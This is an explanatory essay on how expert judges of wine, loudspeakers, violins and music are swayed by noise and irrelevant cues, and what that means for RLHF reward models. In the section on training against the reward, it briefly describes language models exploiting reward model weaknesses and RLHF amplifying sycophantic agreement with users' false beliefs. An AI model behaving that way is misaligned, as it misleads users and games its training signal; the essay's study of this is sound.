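# How expert human evaluators are systematically fooled, and what this means for training AI on human feedback

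## How expert judgement is tested, and how models are trained on it

Expert evaluators are people with training or professional experience in judging a particular kind of thing, such as wine, violins, scientific papers or fingerprints. Institutions rely on them for judgements that no instrument can make, such as which wine gets a gold medal or which paper a journal prints. Psychologists have studied professional judgement closely since the 1950s. They have found that experts often contradict their own earlier verdicts, and that things unrelated to quality, such as a label or an author's name, can change their ratings.

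Developers of AI language models also depend on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with the success of ChatGPT and describes it as now one of several training stages. Some of the other stages reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. RLHF covers qualities that no program can check, including tone, helpfulness and style, and raters' errors in judging these qualities pass into the model.

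Those errors come in two kinds. Noise is random variation, as when the same person gives the same item 88 points in the morning and 84 in the afternoon. Bias is error in a consistent direction, such as two extra points for anything in a heavy bottle.

### Testing a judge without an answer key

Wins and losses show how strong a chess player is, but there is no similar record for a wine judge because nobody knows a wine's true score. Researchers can still test judges by serving them the same wine more than once without telling them, as Robert Hodgson did with the judges of a major US competition. A judge's reliability is how closely their repeated ratings of the same item match, while consensus is how closely different judges agree about it. Researchers commonly report both as correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that one set of ratings doesn't help predict the other.

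*Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) compares studies of wine judges with research on medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. In every field, experts agreed with themselves more than with one another. Wine judges scored substantially lower, on average, than experts in the other fields on both kinds of agreement. Ashton considers both necessary for expertise, and found little support for calling experienced wine judges experts. Individuals varied enormously, in wine as in the other fields.

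Low consensus is perhaps the less damaging finding, since two competent judges may simply like different styles. A judge who cannot repeat a score has no such defence. But noise of this sort has a cheap remedy. Write a single rating as

rating = quality + bias + noise

and let the noise have variance v. If the noise in different ratings is independent, the mean of n ratings has noise variance v/n, so a panel of six cuts it to a sixth. Suppose that each judge alone has a reliability of 0.5, so that noise makes up half the variance of the scores. In the panel's mean the noise falls to a sixth, and the reliability rises to 1 / (1 + 1/6), or about 0.86.

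Averaging does not remove a bias that the judges share. If all six judges add two points for a heavy bottle, their mean also includes those two points. A bias peculiar to one judge affects the mean less as the panel grows. A panel with a reliability of 0.86 may therefore be measuring the wrong thing very consistently. High consensus does not rule this out, because judges who all respond to the same bottle will agree.

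To detect a shared bias, an experimenter has to change an irrelevant cue and nothing else. An irrelevant cue is a feature that changes a rating without changing the quality the rating is meant to measure. Some judges rate the item with the cue and others rate it without, or the same judges rate both versions, disguised so that they don't recognise the item. Subtracting the average rating in one condition from the average in the other gives the effect of the cue. The experimenter doesn't need to know how good the item is, because its quality is the same in both conditions and cancels out.

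Anchoring, a well-studied effect, shows how large that remainder can be. Some people first answer whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, while others answer the same question about $30,000. Everyone then estimates the average price. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), past results indicate that the two groups' estimates can differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the anchors. The people affected confidently deny that the first number influenced them, so asking judges what swayed them is a poor substitute for the experiment.

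A fair objection to this design is that a famous name on a label carries some information, so a judge who is unsure may be sensible to use it. Whether that counts as an error depends on the purpose of the rating. Using the label makes sense for a buyer guessing which of two unopened bottles is better, but it is an error when the score is meant to measure how the wine tastes, because the score then includes the reputation it was meant to test.

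### Where expertise comes from

Daniel Kahneman had built a career on showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were impressively accurate. Despite these different starting points, they found that they mostly agreed. They hold that skilled intuition is a form of recognition that needs two conditions to develop. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

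Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit satisfy both conditions. Some of them could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers who asked them about particular incidents identified a range of cues the nurses had used, some of them new to the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The experienced forecasters followed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock did no better than untrained newspaper readers, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to a lack of cues to learn from in the task itself.

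Feedback can also mislead, and the psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where it does "wicked". His example was an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the infection and made the predictions come true.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the type of task explains much of the dispute over whether experts are any good. Psychologists who saw flawed experts had mostly studied people who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who saw competent ones had mostly studied experts in static subjects such as physics. Shanteau's review found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists,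 court judges and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, later kept the main idea, arguing that expertise requires a predictable task and immediate, accurate feedback.

Reliability alone does not prove such skill, since a clinician can misread a test in the same way every time. Confidence does not prove it either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. He continued to feel certain even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

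In an older experiment, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether 861 patients, each with an independent diagnosis, were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's judgements from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians were inconsistent, whereas an equation treats identical profiles identically. Such an equation removes the noise in a clinician's judgements but keeps the clinician's habits, good and bad, including any tendency to give one scale too much weight.

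People who rate chatbot answers for a living are poorly placed by these standards. They read two answers, pick one and move on, and usually nobody tells them later if the advice they chose was wrong.

### From a human choice to a reward

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because its developers have trained it on examples of good answers. A policy here is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and the base policy is this model's policy before any training on a reward.

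Raters then see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such choices. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which is correct but also longer, more polite and more careful in tone. The recorded choice does not show which of these qualities led the rater to prefer it.

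Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing a perfect one, so developers can ask people for comparisons instead of ideal answers or scores out of ten. But training needs a number for each answer, including answers no person has seen. Developers get this number from a reward model, a second model trained on the human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. They commonly make one by replacing a language model's final output layer with a small component that produces a single score.

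The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of the two answers. The logistic function σ turns any difference z between them into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is the base of natural logarithms. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater should choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because only the differences between rewards matter.

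Developers fit the model by choosing the r that makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. They maximise the average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all the recorded comparisons, where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. When the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, as Liu and colleagues point out. Any feature that helps to predict the choice can receive weight, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

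The formula allows for noise but not for bias. It gives raters some chance of choosing the lower-scoring answer, and these accidents average out with more data. But suppose that raters who compare two answers of equal merit pick the longer one 60 per cent of the time. The formula can reproduce that rate only if the longer answer has a reward higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Another hundred thousand comparisons from the same raters will make that estimate more precise but will not bring it closer to zero. Like Goldberg's equation, a reward model imitates people consistently, leaving out their noise but keeping their bias.

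### Training against the reward

Once developers have a reward model, they no longer need a person to look at every answer. The language model generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described this procedure for summarizing Reddit posts, including a loop in which raters could also compare new samples from the updated model. The 2022 recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT became the standard one. Lambert counts about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

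Maximising the reward alone would be a mistake. The reward model is only an estimate, and it is least trustworthy on answers unlike those the raters compared. A language model free to go anywhere may drift towards such answers and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) did in some of the earliest work of this kind on language models. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the policy π that maximises

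E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of answers y drawn from the policy π for the prompt x, where E_π denotes the average. π₀ is the base policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers drawn from π, where π(y | x) and π₀(y | x) are the probabilities of answer y under the two policies. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to answers that π₀ rarely gave.

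The number β is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly training pushes towards high reward. Take a base policy that adds a polite disclaimer to half its answers, and a trained policy that adds one to all of them but is otherwise unchanged. The divergence between the two is log 2, about 0.69. At β = 1 the change must therefore raise the average reward by more than 0.69 to pay for itself; at β = 10 a gain of 0.07 is enough. (Some authors, Lambert among them, use β for the weight of the penalty itself, so that a larger β there means less pressure.)

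The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it does not distinguish moves towards better answers from moves towards longer ones, because both appear in the formula only as reward.

A wine judge who is biased towards heavy bottles denies a few producers medals they deserved. The bias can't affect how those wines were made, and a winemaker who wanted to exploit it would first have to discover it, one vintage at a time. In RLHF, the same kind of bias becomes part of a score, and training repeatedly adjusts the model to raise that score. Training therefore effectively searches for the bias and can amplify it, as Shapira and colleagues show for agreement with a user's false beliefs.

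## Wine judges: repeated samples, colour and labels

### Three samples from one bottle

From 2005 to 2008, Robert Hodgson hid three samples from a single bottle among the 30 wines given to each panel of four judges at the California State Fair wine competition. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports that about 10 per cent of the judges kept all three samples within one medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The awards depended on the quality of the wine alone in only about half of the panels.

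Most judges fell between those extremes. In *Is Wine Fake?* (2022), the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander says a judge's two scores for the same wine differed by about four points on average, in a competition where most wines scored between 80 and 100.

A rough calculation suggests that, with a gap of that size, luck alone could produce about as many consistent judges as the 10 per cent Hodgson found. If every judge is equally noisy and their errors follow a bell curve, an average gap of four points means errors with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) describes international rules in which bronze starts at 80, silver at 85 and gold at 90. If silver at the fair also covered five points, such a judge would put all three samples in the same five-point band about 15 per cent of the time. The fair's own bands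 may have been different.

A competition therefore needs more than one set of hidden repeats to identify its good judges, and it may need them for each kind of wine. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* describes an experiment in which members of the American Association of Wine Economists tasted three hidden pours of one Sauvignon Blanc and three of one Pinotage, a South African red, along with five other wines of each grape. Tasters who were reliable on the repeated Sauvignon Blanc were mostly reliable on the other Sauvignon Blancs too, but the connection was minimal for Pinotage.

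Hodgson later followed wines that had entered three or more competitions. Alexander reports that 84 per cent of those that won a gold at one competition won no medal in at least one other. This sounds worse than it is, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to fail. A wine with a 50 per cent chance of a medal each time would miss out at least once in three further attempts 87.5 per cent of the time. Still, a 50 per cent chance of any medal is low for a wine that one panel thought worth a gold.

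### White wine dyed red

Hodgson's repeated samples measure noise, not bias. The most famous attempt to find a bias in wine tasters used red dye. Much of *The Guardian*'s account of it, which Alexander quotes, is wrong. The newspaper reported that a researcher in Bordeaux gave 54 wine experts a red and a white, and that they praised the crushed red fruit in the red without noticing that both glasses came from one bottle.

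In *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) began by studying experts, but only through their writing. They used software to find which words tended to occur together in about 15,000 tasting notes from four professional sources, including the critic Robert Parker. In all four sources, the main division was between words for red wine and words for white. The notes described reds as smelling of cherry, blackcurrant and tobacco, and whites of honey, lemon and butter. Most of these things are roughly the colour of the wine, so the researchers suspected that tasters were describing what they saw.

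In one experiment, 54 undergraduates in oenology, the study of wine and winemaking, compared a white Bordeaux with a red one. Each student listed words for the wines' smells and marked which wine had more of each. A week later the students got their own lists back in alphabetical order, without the marks, along with two glasses of the same white wine, one of which had been coloured red with a dye made from grapes. They again had to assign every word to one glass or the other, and they generally gave the dyed wine the words they had earlier used for the real red.

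Nobody asked the students what colour the wines were or whether the two were the same, so the results don't show whether they would have spotted the trick. The forced choice is a more serious problem. A student who smelled no raspberry in either glass still had to assign "raspberry" to one of them, and the obvious difference between the glasses was their colour. Students could therefore have sorted every word on the list by colour because it influenced them slightly, or because they had to choose and had no better basis. The results show the direction of colour's effect but are a poor guide to its size. Morrot and colleagues also mention other trials in which people sniffed a wine they couldn't see and named its colour correctly about 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

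The experiment also depends on the dye having no smell. To check this, 50 other people each took six tests, using opaque glasses under red light. Each test had three glasses, either two dyed and one undyed or the reverse, and the taster had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give about 100 correct answers in 300 tests. There were 120, which Morrot and colleagues took as evidence that the tasters could not tell the wines apart.

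The numbers point the other way. The standard deviation of the number of correct guesses is √(300 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 8.2, so 120 is about 2.4 standard deviations above chance. People who were only guessing would do that well about once in a hundred attempts. If the tasters really noticed the dye in a share d of the tests and guessed in the rest, then

d + (1 − d)/3 = 0.4

and d is 0.1. The researchers added that no individual got more than four tests out of six right. But 50 people who were all guessing would produce that outcome only about 40 per cent of the time, and 50 people with a 40 per cent success rate would still produce it about 12 per cent of the time, so it does little to decide the matter.

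A dye that people notice in one test out of ten probably doesn't smell of raspberries. But even a faint difference might affect a forced choice between two otherwise identical wines, and this evidence doesn't support the claim that the dye was odourless.

Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003) ran a better test in *The Nose Knows*. Their 29 experts included winemakers, wine judges, critics and merchants from six regions of New Zealand. Each expert smelled a Chardonnay and a Pinot Noir and chose two words to describe each. They then rated 16 glasses on all four words, along a line from "absent" to "extreme", so they could report a smell in both wines or in neither. The glasses held the two original wines, the Chardonnay dyed gold to look older, and the Chardonnay dyed red. Each wine came twice in clear glasses and twice in black ones. The dyed wine was the same in both kinds of glass, so the smell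 of the dye can't explain a difference in ratings between them.

Colour biased the experts. When they could not see the red-dyed Chardonnay, they rated it higher on their white-wine words and told it apart from a red more accurately. But even in clear glasses, they rated it higher on the white-wine words than on the red-wine words. The dye weakened a correct judgement without overturning it, a smaller effect than newspaper accounts suggest. The gold dye had no measurable effect, perhaps because a deeper colour suggests more oak and less fresh fruit, and the experts' white-wine words included both.

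Parr and colleagues had expected novices to resist the dye better because they know less about how a red wine should smell. They repeated the experiment with 23 social drinkers and found no significant difference between clear and black glasses, but this was not because the drinkers described the wine accurately. Their average ratings of the dyed wine on white-wine words and red-wine words were within 10 points of each other on the 100-point scale. The experts' knowledge made them prone to a specific mistake, but they still described the wine better than the novices did.

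Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), at the University of Mainz, also used ratings instead of a forced choice in *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red wine?*, with black glasses as a control. Their tasters smelled red-wine odours more strongly in a white Scheurebe when it was dyed red. When black glasses hid the colour, they still smelled some of those odours in the white wine, though less than in a real red. The researchers propose that white wine contains a little of what people smell in reds, and that seeing red draws tasters' attention to those odours, so they give them too much weight.

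Colour also influences how experts rate undyed wines. Nguyen and Durner (2024), in *Sensory Evaluation of Wine Aroma*, had experts rate 48 ordinary wines, first in black glasses and then in clear ones. Once the experts could see the colour, their ratings for citrus and stone fruit generally went up for the whites and down for the reds, while their ratings for red fruit, dark fruit and oak generally went down for the whites and up for the reds. Even with the colour hidden, the experts rated three oaked Chardonnays high in red and dark fruit, apparently because they smelled the oak, guessed that the wine was red, and rated the fruit to match.

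A warning would probably not help. Parr and colleagues cite an experiment with flavoured drinks in which tasters knew that the colour might not match the flavour, but the colour still influenced them significantly.

### Origins and prices

Unlike colour, a name on a label is not a property of the wine. *Soil types as extrinsic cues differentially shape sensory perception of German Riesling* describes an experiment with 20 wine experts and 20 Rieslings from four kinds of soil. The experimenters also blended all 20 wines into one. The experts first rated the wines and the blend without knowing the soils. In a second session, they saw a soil type beside each glass and were served the blend eight times, twice under each of the four soil names.

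The experts found the blend flintier when it was labelled slate than when it had no label, and less flinty under each of the other three names. When it was labelled shell limestone, they found it chalkier. Flint and slate are different rocks, and geologists have largely disproved the idea that vines pass on mineral flavours from the soil. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly between repeats of the blend under the same name. Hidden repeats would not have exposed this bias, because the same label shifted the ratings in the same direction each time.

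The experiment in *Nothing Good Ever Came from New Jersey* (Ashton, 2014) is harder to interpret. Ashton first served red wines from New Jersey and California to wine club members and experienced professionals, who knew only the colour. Neither group's enjoyment differed between the two states. Ashton then told other tasters that some of the wines came from New Jersey, but not which ones. Those who believed a wine was from New Jersey enjoyed it less than those who believed the same wine was Californian, and its true origin made no difference. The tasters formed these beliefs themselves, so some may have decided a wine was from New Jersey because they disliked it. Bodington instead describes the judges as having been told a false origin, which would be a cleaner design.

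Experiments with false prices and labels avoid that problem. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes one in which Hilke Plassmann and colleagues served the same wine at different stated prices. People reported more pleasure at the higher price, and brain scans showed a matching difference. Alexander cites another, in which Geoffrey Lewis and colleagues put wine into bottles with other labels. People who had completed a tasting course judged the wine by the label rather than the contents.

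The timing of the information can also matter. In an experiment with beer that contained a little vinegar, people who were told about the vinegar before drinking liked the beer less than people who were told after drinking but before rating it. If the information had only changed what people were willing to say, the two groups should have given similar ratings. Goldstein and colleagues take the difference to mean that the information changed the experience of drinking.

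In their own study, 506 volunteers at 17 tastings in the United States gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew the price or anything else about a wine except its colour. The researchers fitted a line relating each rating to the logarithm of the price, with separate slopes for the 12 per cent of volunteers who had some wine training and for everyone else. On a 100-point scale, untrained tasters rated a wine that cost ten times as much about four points lower on average, while trained tasters rated it about seven points higher.

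The difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p = 0.015). The evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine is weaker. If price made no difference to them, chance alone would produce an effect at least as large, in either direction, nearly one time in ten. The model also explains only half a per cent of the variation in ratings. About four-fifths of the wines cost between $6 and $15, so the study provides little evidence about very expensive wines. Price also can't show which ratings are correct, since people pay for scarcity and reputation as well. The results are still evidence against the assumption that an ordinary drinker will enjoy a wine more because experts and the market value it.

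### Biases that remain in a blind tasting

Competitions usually hide the label and the price. This removes the cues used in the last few experiments, but Bodington lists several that remain.

The order in which judges taste wines can affect their scores. At many competitions, judges taste and score one wine at a time, without going back. Experiments in the 1950s found that tasters who worked this way favoured the early wines. In a later study, more knowledgeable tasters were more prone than less knowledgeable ones to favour the first and last wines in a series. Some judges admit they are tempted to overrate a dry, sharp wine when it comes as a relief after several sweetish, alcoholic ones. At the "Judgment of Paris" in 1976, French experts tasting blind put Californian wines ahead of famous French ones among both the reds and the whites. They too scored one wine at a time, but the organisers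 never revealed the order, so nobody can say how much it affected the result.

If the whole panel tastes the wines in the same order, averaging the scores will not remove the resulting bias. In the Riesling experiment, each judge tasted in a different order, and the orders were balanced so that no wine had a favourable position overall. This takes little extra work beyond careful pouring.

Medal thresholds distort scores in another way. In about 8,400 ratings under the international rules, scores piled up just below the cut-offs for bronze, silver and gold. Perhaps a judge decides against a silver first and then writes down 84. If so, the 84 means "not quite a silver" and should not be averaged as if it were exactly one point less than 85. Bodington suggests that such scores may be more accurate as a ranking than as a measurement. Judges favour certain numbers even without medals to consider.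 At a competition that used a scale from 50 to 100, scores bunched at nearly every multiple of five.

Judges in "blind" tastings often still have information that can shape their expectations. The forms at the California State Fair list each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol content and residual sugar next to the space for the score. Given the Riesling experiment, some of this probably affects the ratings, although Bodington notes that nobody has yet tested it. A judge may also assume that producers enter only their better wines, and so hesitate to give any wine a very low score. There may be financial pressure too, since some judges told Bodington that competition officials had asked them for more gold medals to keep the entrants happy. There is no documented analysis of how often this happens.

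### What trained tasters do well

Some people can identify wines by taste more accurately than guessing can explain. Candidates for the title of Master Sommelier taste six wines blind and have to name the grape, the year and the place of origin, down to the vineyard if they can. Alexander reports that about 92 per cent fail, and considers the standard too strict for anyone to pass by luck. The examiners have not opened their results to researchers, but the results of the annual tasting match between Oxford and Cambridge are public. In 2017 the best tasters correctly named the grape and the country of four wines out of six. Most of the contestants misidentified the same wines, as one would expect if some wines are harder to recognise.

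Untrained drinkers find much easier tasks difficult. Goldstein and colleagues describe a test in which Roman Weil asked people to pick the odd one out of three glasses containing a producer's regular wine and its far more expensive reserve. They succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected from guessing. Of those who could tell the two wines apart, only half preferred the reserve.

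Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than about those they liked. A competition can therefore trust a panel's rejections more than its choices between silver and gold, though producers advertise the gold medals.

In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) examined the scores that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' scores correlated strongly and positively with their colleagues' scores, but about 10 per cent of the judges were indistinguishable from people assigning scores at random. A judge with steady but unusual tastes might also look random, which is a reason to use hidden repeats as well. In the State Fair's 2019 data, most correlations between pairs of judges were between 0.3 and 0.7.

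Correlations of that size between two judges are modest, but they are high enough to make a panel's average score useful. If any two judges' scores correlate at 0.5, the average score of a panel of four should correlate at 0.8 with that of another panel like it. The correlation between panels would be 0.63 if any two judges correlated at 0.3, and 0.90 if they correlated at 0.7. Some of this agreement may come from the printed form, which tells every judge the grape and the sugar level.

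Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise would predict that tasters are better at naming wines than at scoring them. A trainee who misidentifies a Grenache can check the bottle a minute later, and candidates for the sommelier examination typically practise this way for ten years. A judge who gives a wine 91 points has no correct score to check against. So expert tasters can learn to recognise grapes and regions, and they describe a wine's smell better than novices do, even when a dye misleads them, but few can reliably tell a silver medal from a gold on a single tasting. Training also doesn't protect them from being misled by a colour or name they associate with a flavour. In the experiments with dye and soil types, they had learned those associations through their training.

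## Listeners who can see: loudspeakers, violins and music competitions

### Loudspeakers behind a screen

A label can change how experts say a wine tastes, but many audio professionals believed they could ignore such cues when they listened. When Sean Olive joined the audio company Harman International to introduce blind listening tests, some of its engineering, sales and marketing staff objected that trained people like them were immune. Olive (2009) recalls in *The Dishonesty of Sighted Listening Tests* that no published study had settled the question, so he and a colleague, Floyd Toole, ran one on Harman's own employees.

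In *Hearing is Believing vs. Believing is Hearing*, Toole and Olive (1994) had 40 employees rate four loudspeakers on a ten-point scale. Two of them, G and D, were large, expensive Harman models that differed only in their crossovers, the circuits that divide the sound between the drivers. T was a prestigious competitor's model. S was a tiny, cheap plastic Harman system that had done better in earlier tests than its size and price suggested. A cloth screen hid the loudspeakers from 25 of the listeners. The other 15 could see them and knew each one's brand, model and price. Everyone heard the same four pieces of music. The experimenters matched the loudspeakers for loudness to within half a decibel and changed their positions halfway through.

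Listeners who could see the loudspeakers preferred T to S, while the blind listeners did not. Many of them admitted afterwards that they had expected S to sound inferior. The sighted listeners also rated G and D higher than the blind listeners did. G and D were the largest and most expensive models and were made by Harman, the listeners' employer, so the experiment can't show which of these advantages mattered most. Loyalty to Harman can't fully explain the results, because S was also a Harman product.

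The loudspeakers were tested in two sets of positions. A loudspeaker sounds different in different parts of a room, and for listeners who couldn't see the loudspeakers, position affected their ratings more than which model was playing. They had no clear preference with the loudspeakers in the first set of positions and strong preferences in the second. The ratings of listeners who could see the loudspeakers hardly changed.

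If seeing a product simply added a bonus to its score, moving it would still have changed the score by as much as before. The Harman results look more like

rating = a × quality + bias + noise

where quality means how good the loudspeaker sounds in its current position, and a is much smaller for people who can see it. Subtracting the bias from the sighted ratings would not turn them into blind ones, because they contain less information about the sound. Toole and Olive suggest one possible reason: people who have already given a brand a score may be reluctant to change it.

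In a second experiment, four experienced listeners did the test blind and then repeated it in the same seats with the screen removed. The blind ratings were close, with D and S slightly ahead. Once the listeners could see the loudspeakers, the ratings for G and D rose by roughly what the scale defines as a moderate preference, or 1.5 points. T rose slightly and S fell slightly. The position of the loudspeakers and the choice of music also seemed to affect the ratings much less than in the blind test. With only four listeners, the evidence for these two changes is weak (p = 0.07 for position and 0.08 for music), but the first experiment gives stronger evidence that position mattered less (p = 0.03).

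The blind listeners were responding to physical differences in the sound. Ratings of T varied by 2.3 points depending on where people sat, and measurements showed that its sound changed unusually with angle. Harman had been selling G and D as separate German and European versions of one loudspeaker, but replaced them with a single model because blind listeners showed no reliable preference between them.

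What the listeners saw affected experienced and inexperienced people about equally, though the sighted group included only eight experienced listeners, so the test could have missed some protection from experience. Training did reduce the noise in listeners' ratings. *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (Olive, 2003) compared a panel of 12 trained listeners with 256 untrained ones, including audio dealers and professional reviewers. A statistic that compares the differences between loudspeakers with the random variation in a listener's ratings was 3 to 27 times higher for the trained panel than for the other groups. All the groups still generally preferred the same loudspeakers.

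### Old violins and new ones

Most celebrated violinists since the early 1800s have played instruments by Antonio Stradivari or Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù", and many people believe that no modern maker can match their sound. In September 2010, the acoustician Claudia Fritz and the violin maker Joseph Curtin borrowed two Stradivaris and a Guarneri, together worth about $10 million, to compare with three new violins worth about a hundredth as much. *Preferences among old and new violins*, which they published with colleagues in 2012, describes how 21 experienced violinists tried all six in a dimly lit hotel room in Indianapolis. The players wore darkened welders' goggles, and a dab of scent under each chinrest masked any distinctive smell. The researcher who laid out the violins also wore goggles.

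After 20 minutes with all six violins, 13 of the 21 players chose a new one to take home. Eight of them picked the same new violin. Only one player chose the older Stradivari, and six named it as their least favourite. The researchers also asked the players to guess where and when their chosen violin was made. Of the 17 who responded, seven had no idea, seven mistook old for new or the reverse, and three were right. One player thought a Stradivari was "definitely" modern because it was so bright and lacked depth.

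Quick choices were less informative. Earlier in the session, the players compared violins in pairs, with one minute on each violin. When one pair was repeated, only 11 of the 21 players made the same choice as before, about as many as expected by chance. The two violins may have been about equally good, or a minute may have been too short.

Several well-known soloists objected to the hotel room. They said that old Italian violins may sound quiet to the player but project well, meaning they carry to the back of a concert hall. Yong (2014), in *Stradivarius Violins Aren't Better Than New Ones*, quotes a remark attributed to one distinguished violinist: "You don't test a Ferrari in a parking lot." Other critics wanted better Stradivaris or more time. Curtin and Fritz replied in *Response to criticisms of Preferences among old and new violins* that touring soloists often play in hotel rooms,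 and that violinists looking for an instrument routinely reject one after a few minutes. But Curtin recounts in Joseph Curtin Studios' *Stradivari in Paris* that they also accepted an offer of help from one critic, the French soloist Hugues Borsarello.

Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2014) report the resulting experiment in *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*. Ten soloists each tried the violins for 75 minutes in a rehearsal room and 75 minutes in a 300-seat concert hall. They used their own bows, and in the hall they could play with a pianist or ask a listener of their choice for advice. Five of the six old violins were Stradivaris. To prevent tampering, a dealer looked after the old violins and Curtin the new ones, and neither could touch the other's without supervision.

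Six of the ten soloists picked a new violin when asked to choose one for an imaginary concert tour. Yong describes a scoring system in which a violin gained points for a place in a soloist's top four and lost one for each rejection. The new violins scored 35 points in total and the old ones 4. When the soloists guessed the ages of violins they played, they were right 33 times and wrong 31 times, and gave five answers too vague to count. Curtin argues that the goggles hadn't dulled the soloists' judgement in general, because they readily distinguished violins they liked from those they disliked.

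In *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*, Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017) tested how the violins sounded to an audience. Soloists played behind a screen that let sound through, for 55 listeners near Paris and 82 in New York. Both audiences thought the new violins projected better than the Stradivaris, and the New York audience also preferred them. At the Paris event, seven soloists then played their own violins while listeners guessed whether each was old or new. Only 122 of 273 guesses (45 per cent) were correct. Most of the audience mistook one old violin for new and one new violin for old, and with only seven violins, two such mistakes are enough to bring the total below half.

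None of these experiments measured how much a famous name influences a violinist, because nobody rated the same violins both with and without knowing what they were. The closest evidence is an anecdote from John Soloninka, one of the Indianapolis players. He later spent an hour with a Stradivari and a Guarneri, was amazed by them, and was sure he could recognise the Stradivari among other violins. In a blind test later that day, he felt the same "magic" in new violins and preferred one of them.

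The preference for new violins may also depend on which ones the researchers used, since they could choose the best of a large pool of new instruments but had fewer old ones to choose from. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* (2021) criticises live tests for failing to match loudness or allow for fading memory, and points out that Stradivaris have done better in blind tests with recordings, where listeners could switch freely between violins. But a louder violin may be better for a soloist who has to be heard over an orchestra. These objections matter less for the guesses about age. If old violins had an unmistakable sound, the soloists should have recognised it even in instruments they didn't like.

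### Picking the winner with the sound off

Competition juries usually watch the musicians they are judging. In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), Chia-Jung Tsay tested how much this might matter by giving people six-second clips of the three finalists in each of ten classical competitions and asking them to pick the winner. Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez summarise the results in *When eyes outvote ears* (2026). Professional musicians who watched silent video picked the winner 47 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Those who only heard the music were right 26 per cent of the time, and those who had both sound and video were right 30 per cent of the time. Novices did about as well as the professionals. In another of Tsay's experiments, people chose correctly 49 per cent of the time from video showing only moving outlines.

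Tsay concluded that the original juries had given far too much weight to what they saw, according to WGBH's *How to win that music competition* (2013). But an answer in these experiments counted as correct if it matched the jury's decision. Silent video could therefore reveal the winner either because appearances swayed the jury or because better musicians also tend to move more expressively. In the same interview, Tsay described visible passion, involvement and creativity as part of a high-quality performance, which would make them relevant to the jury's decision.

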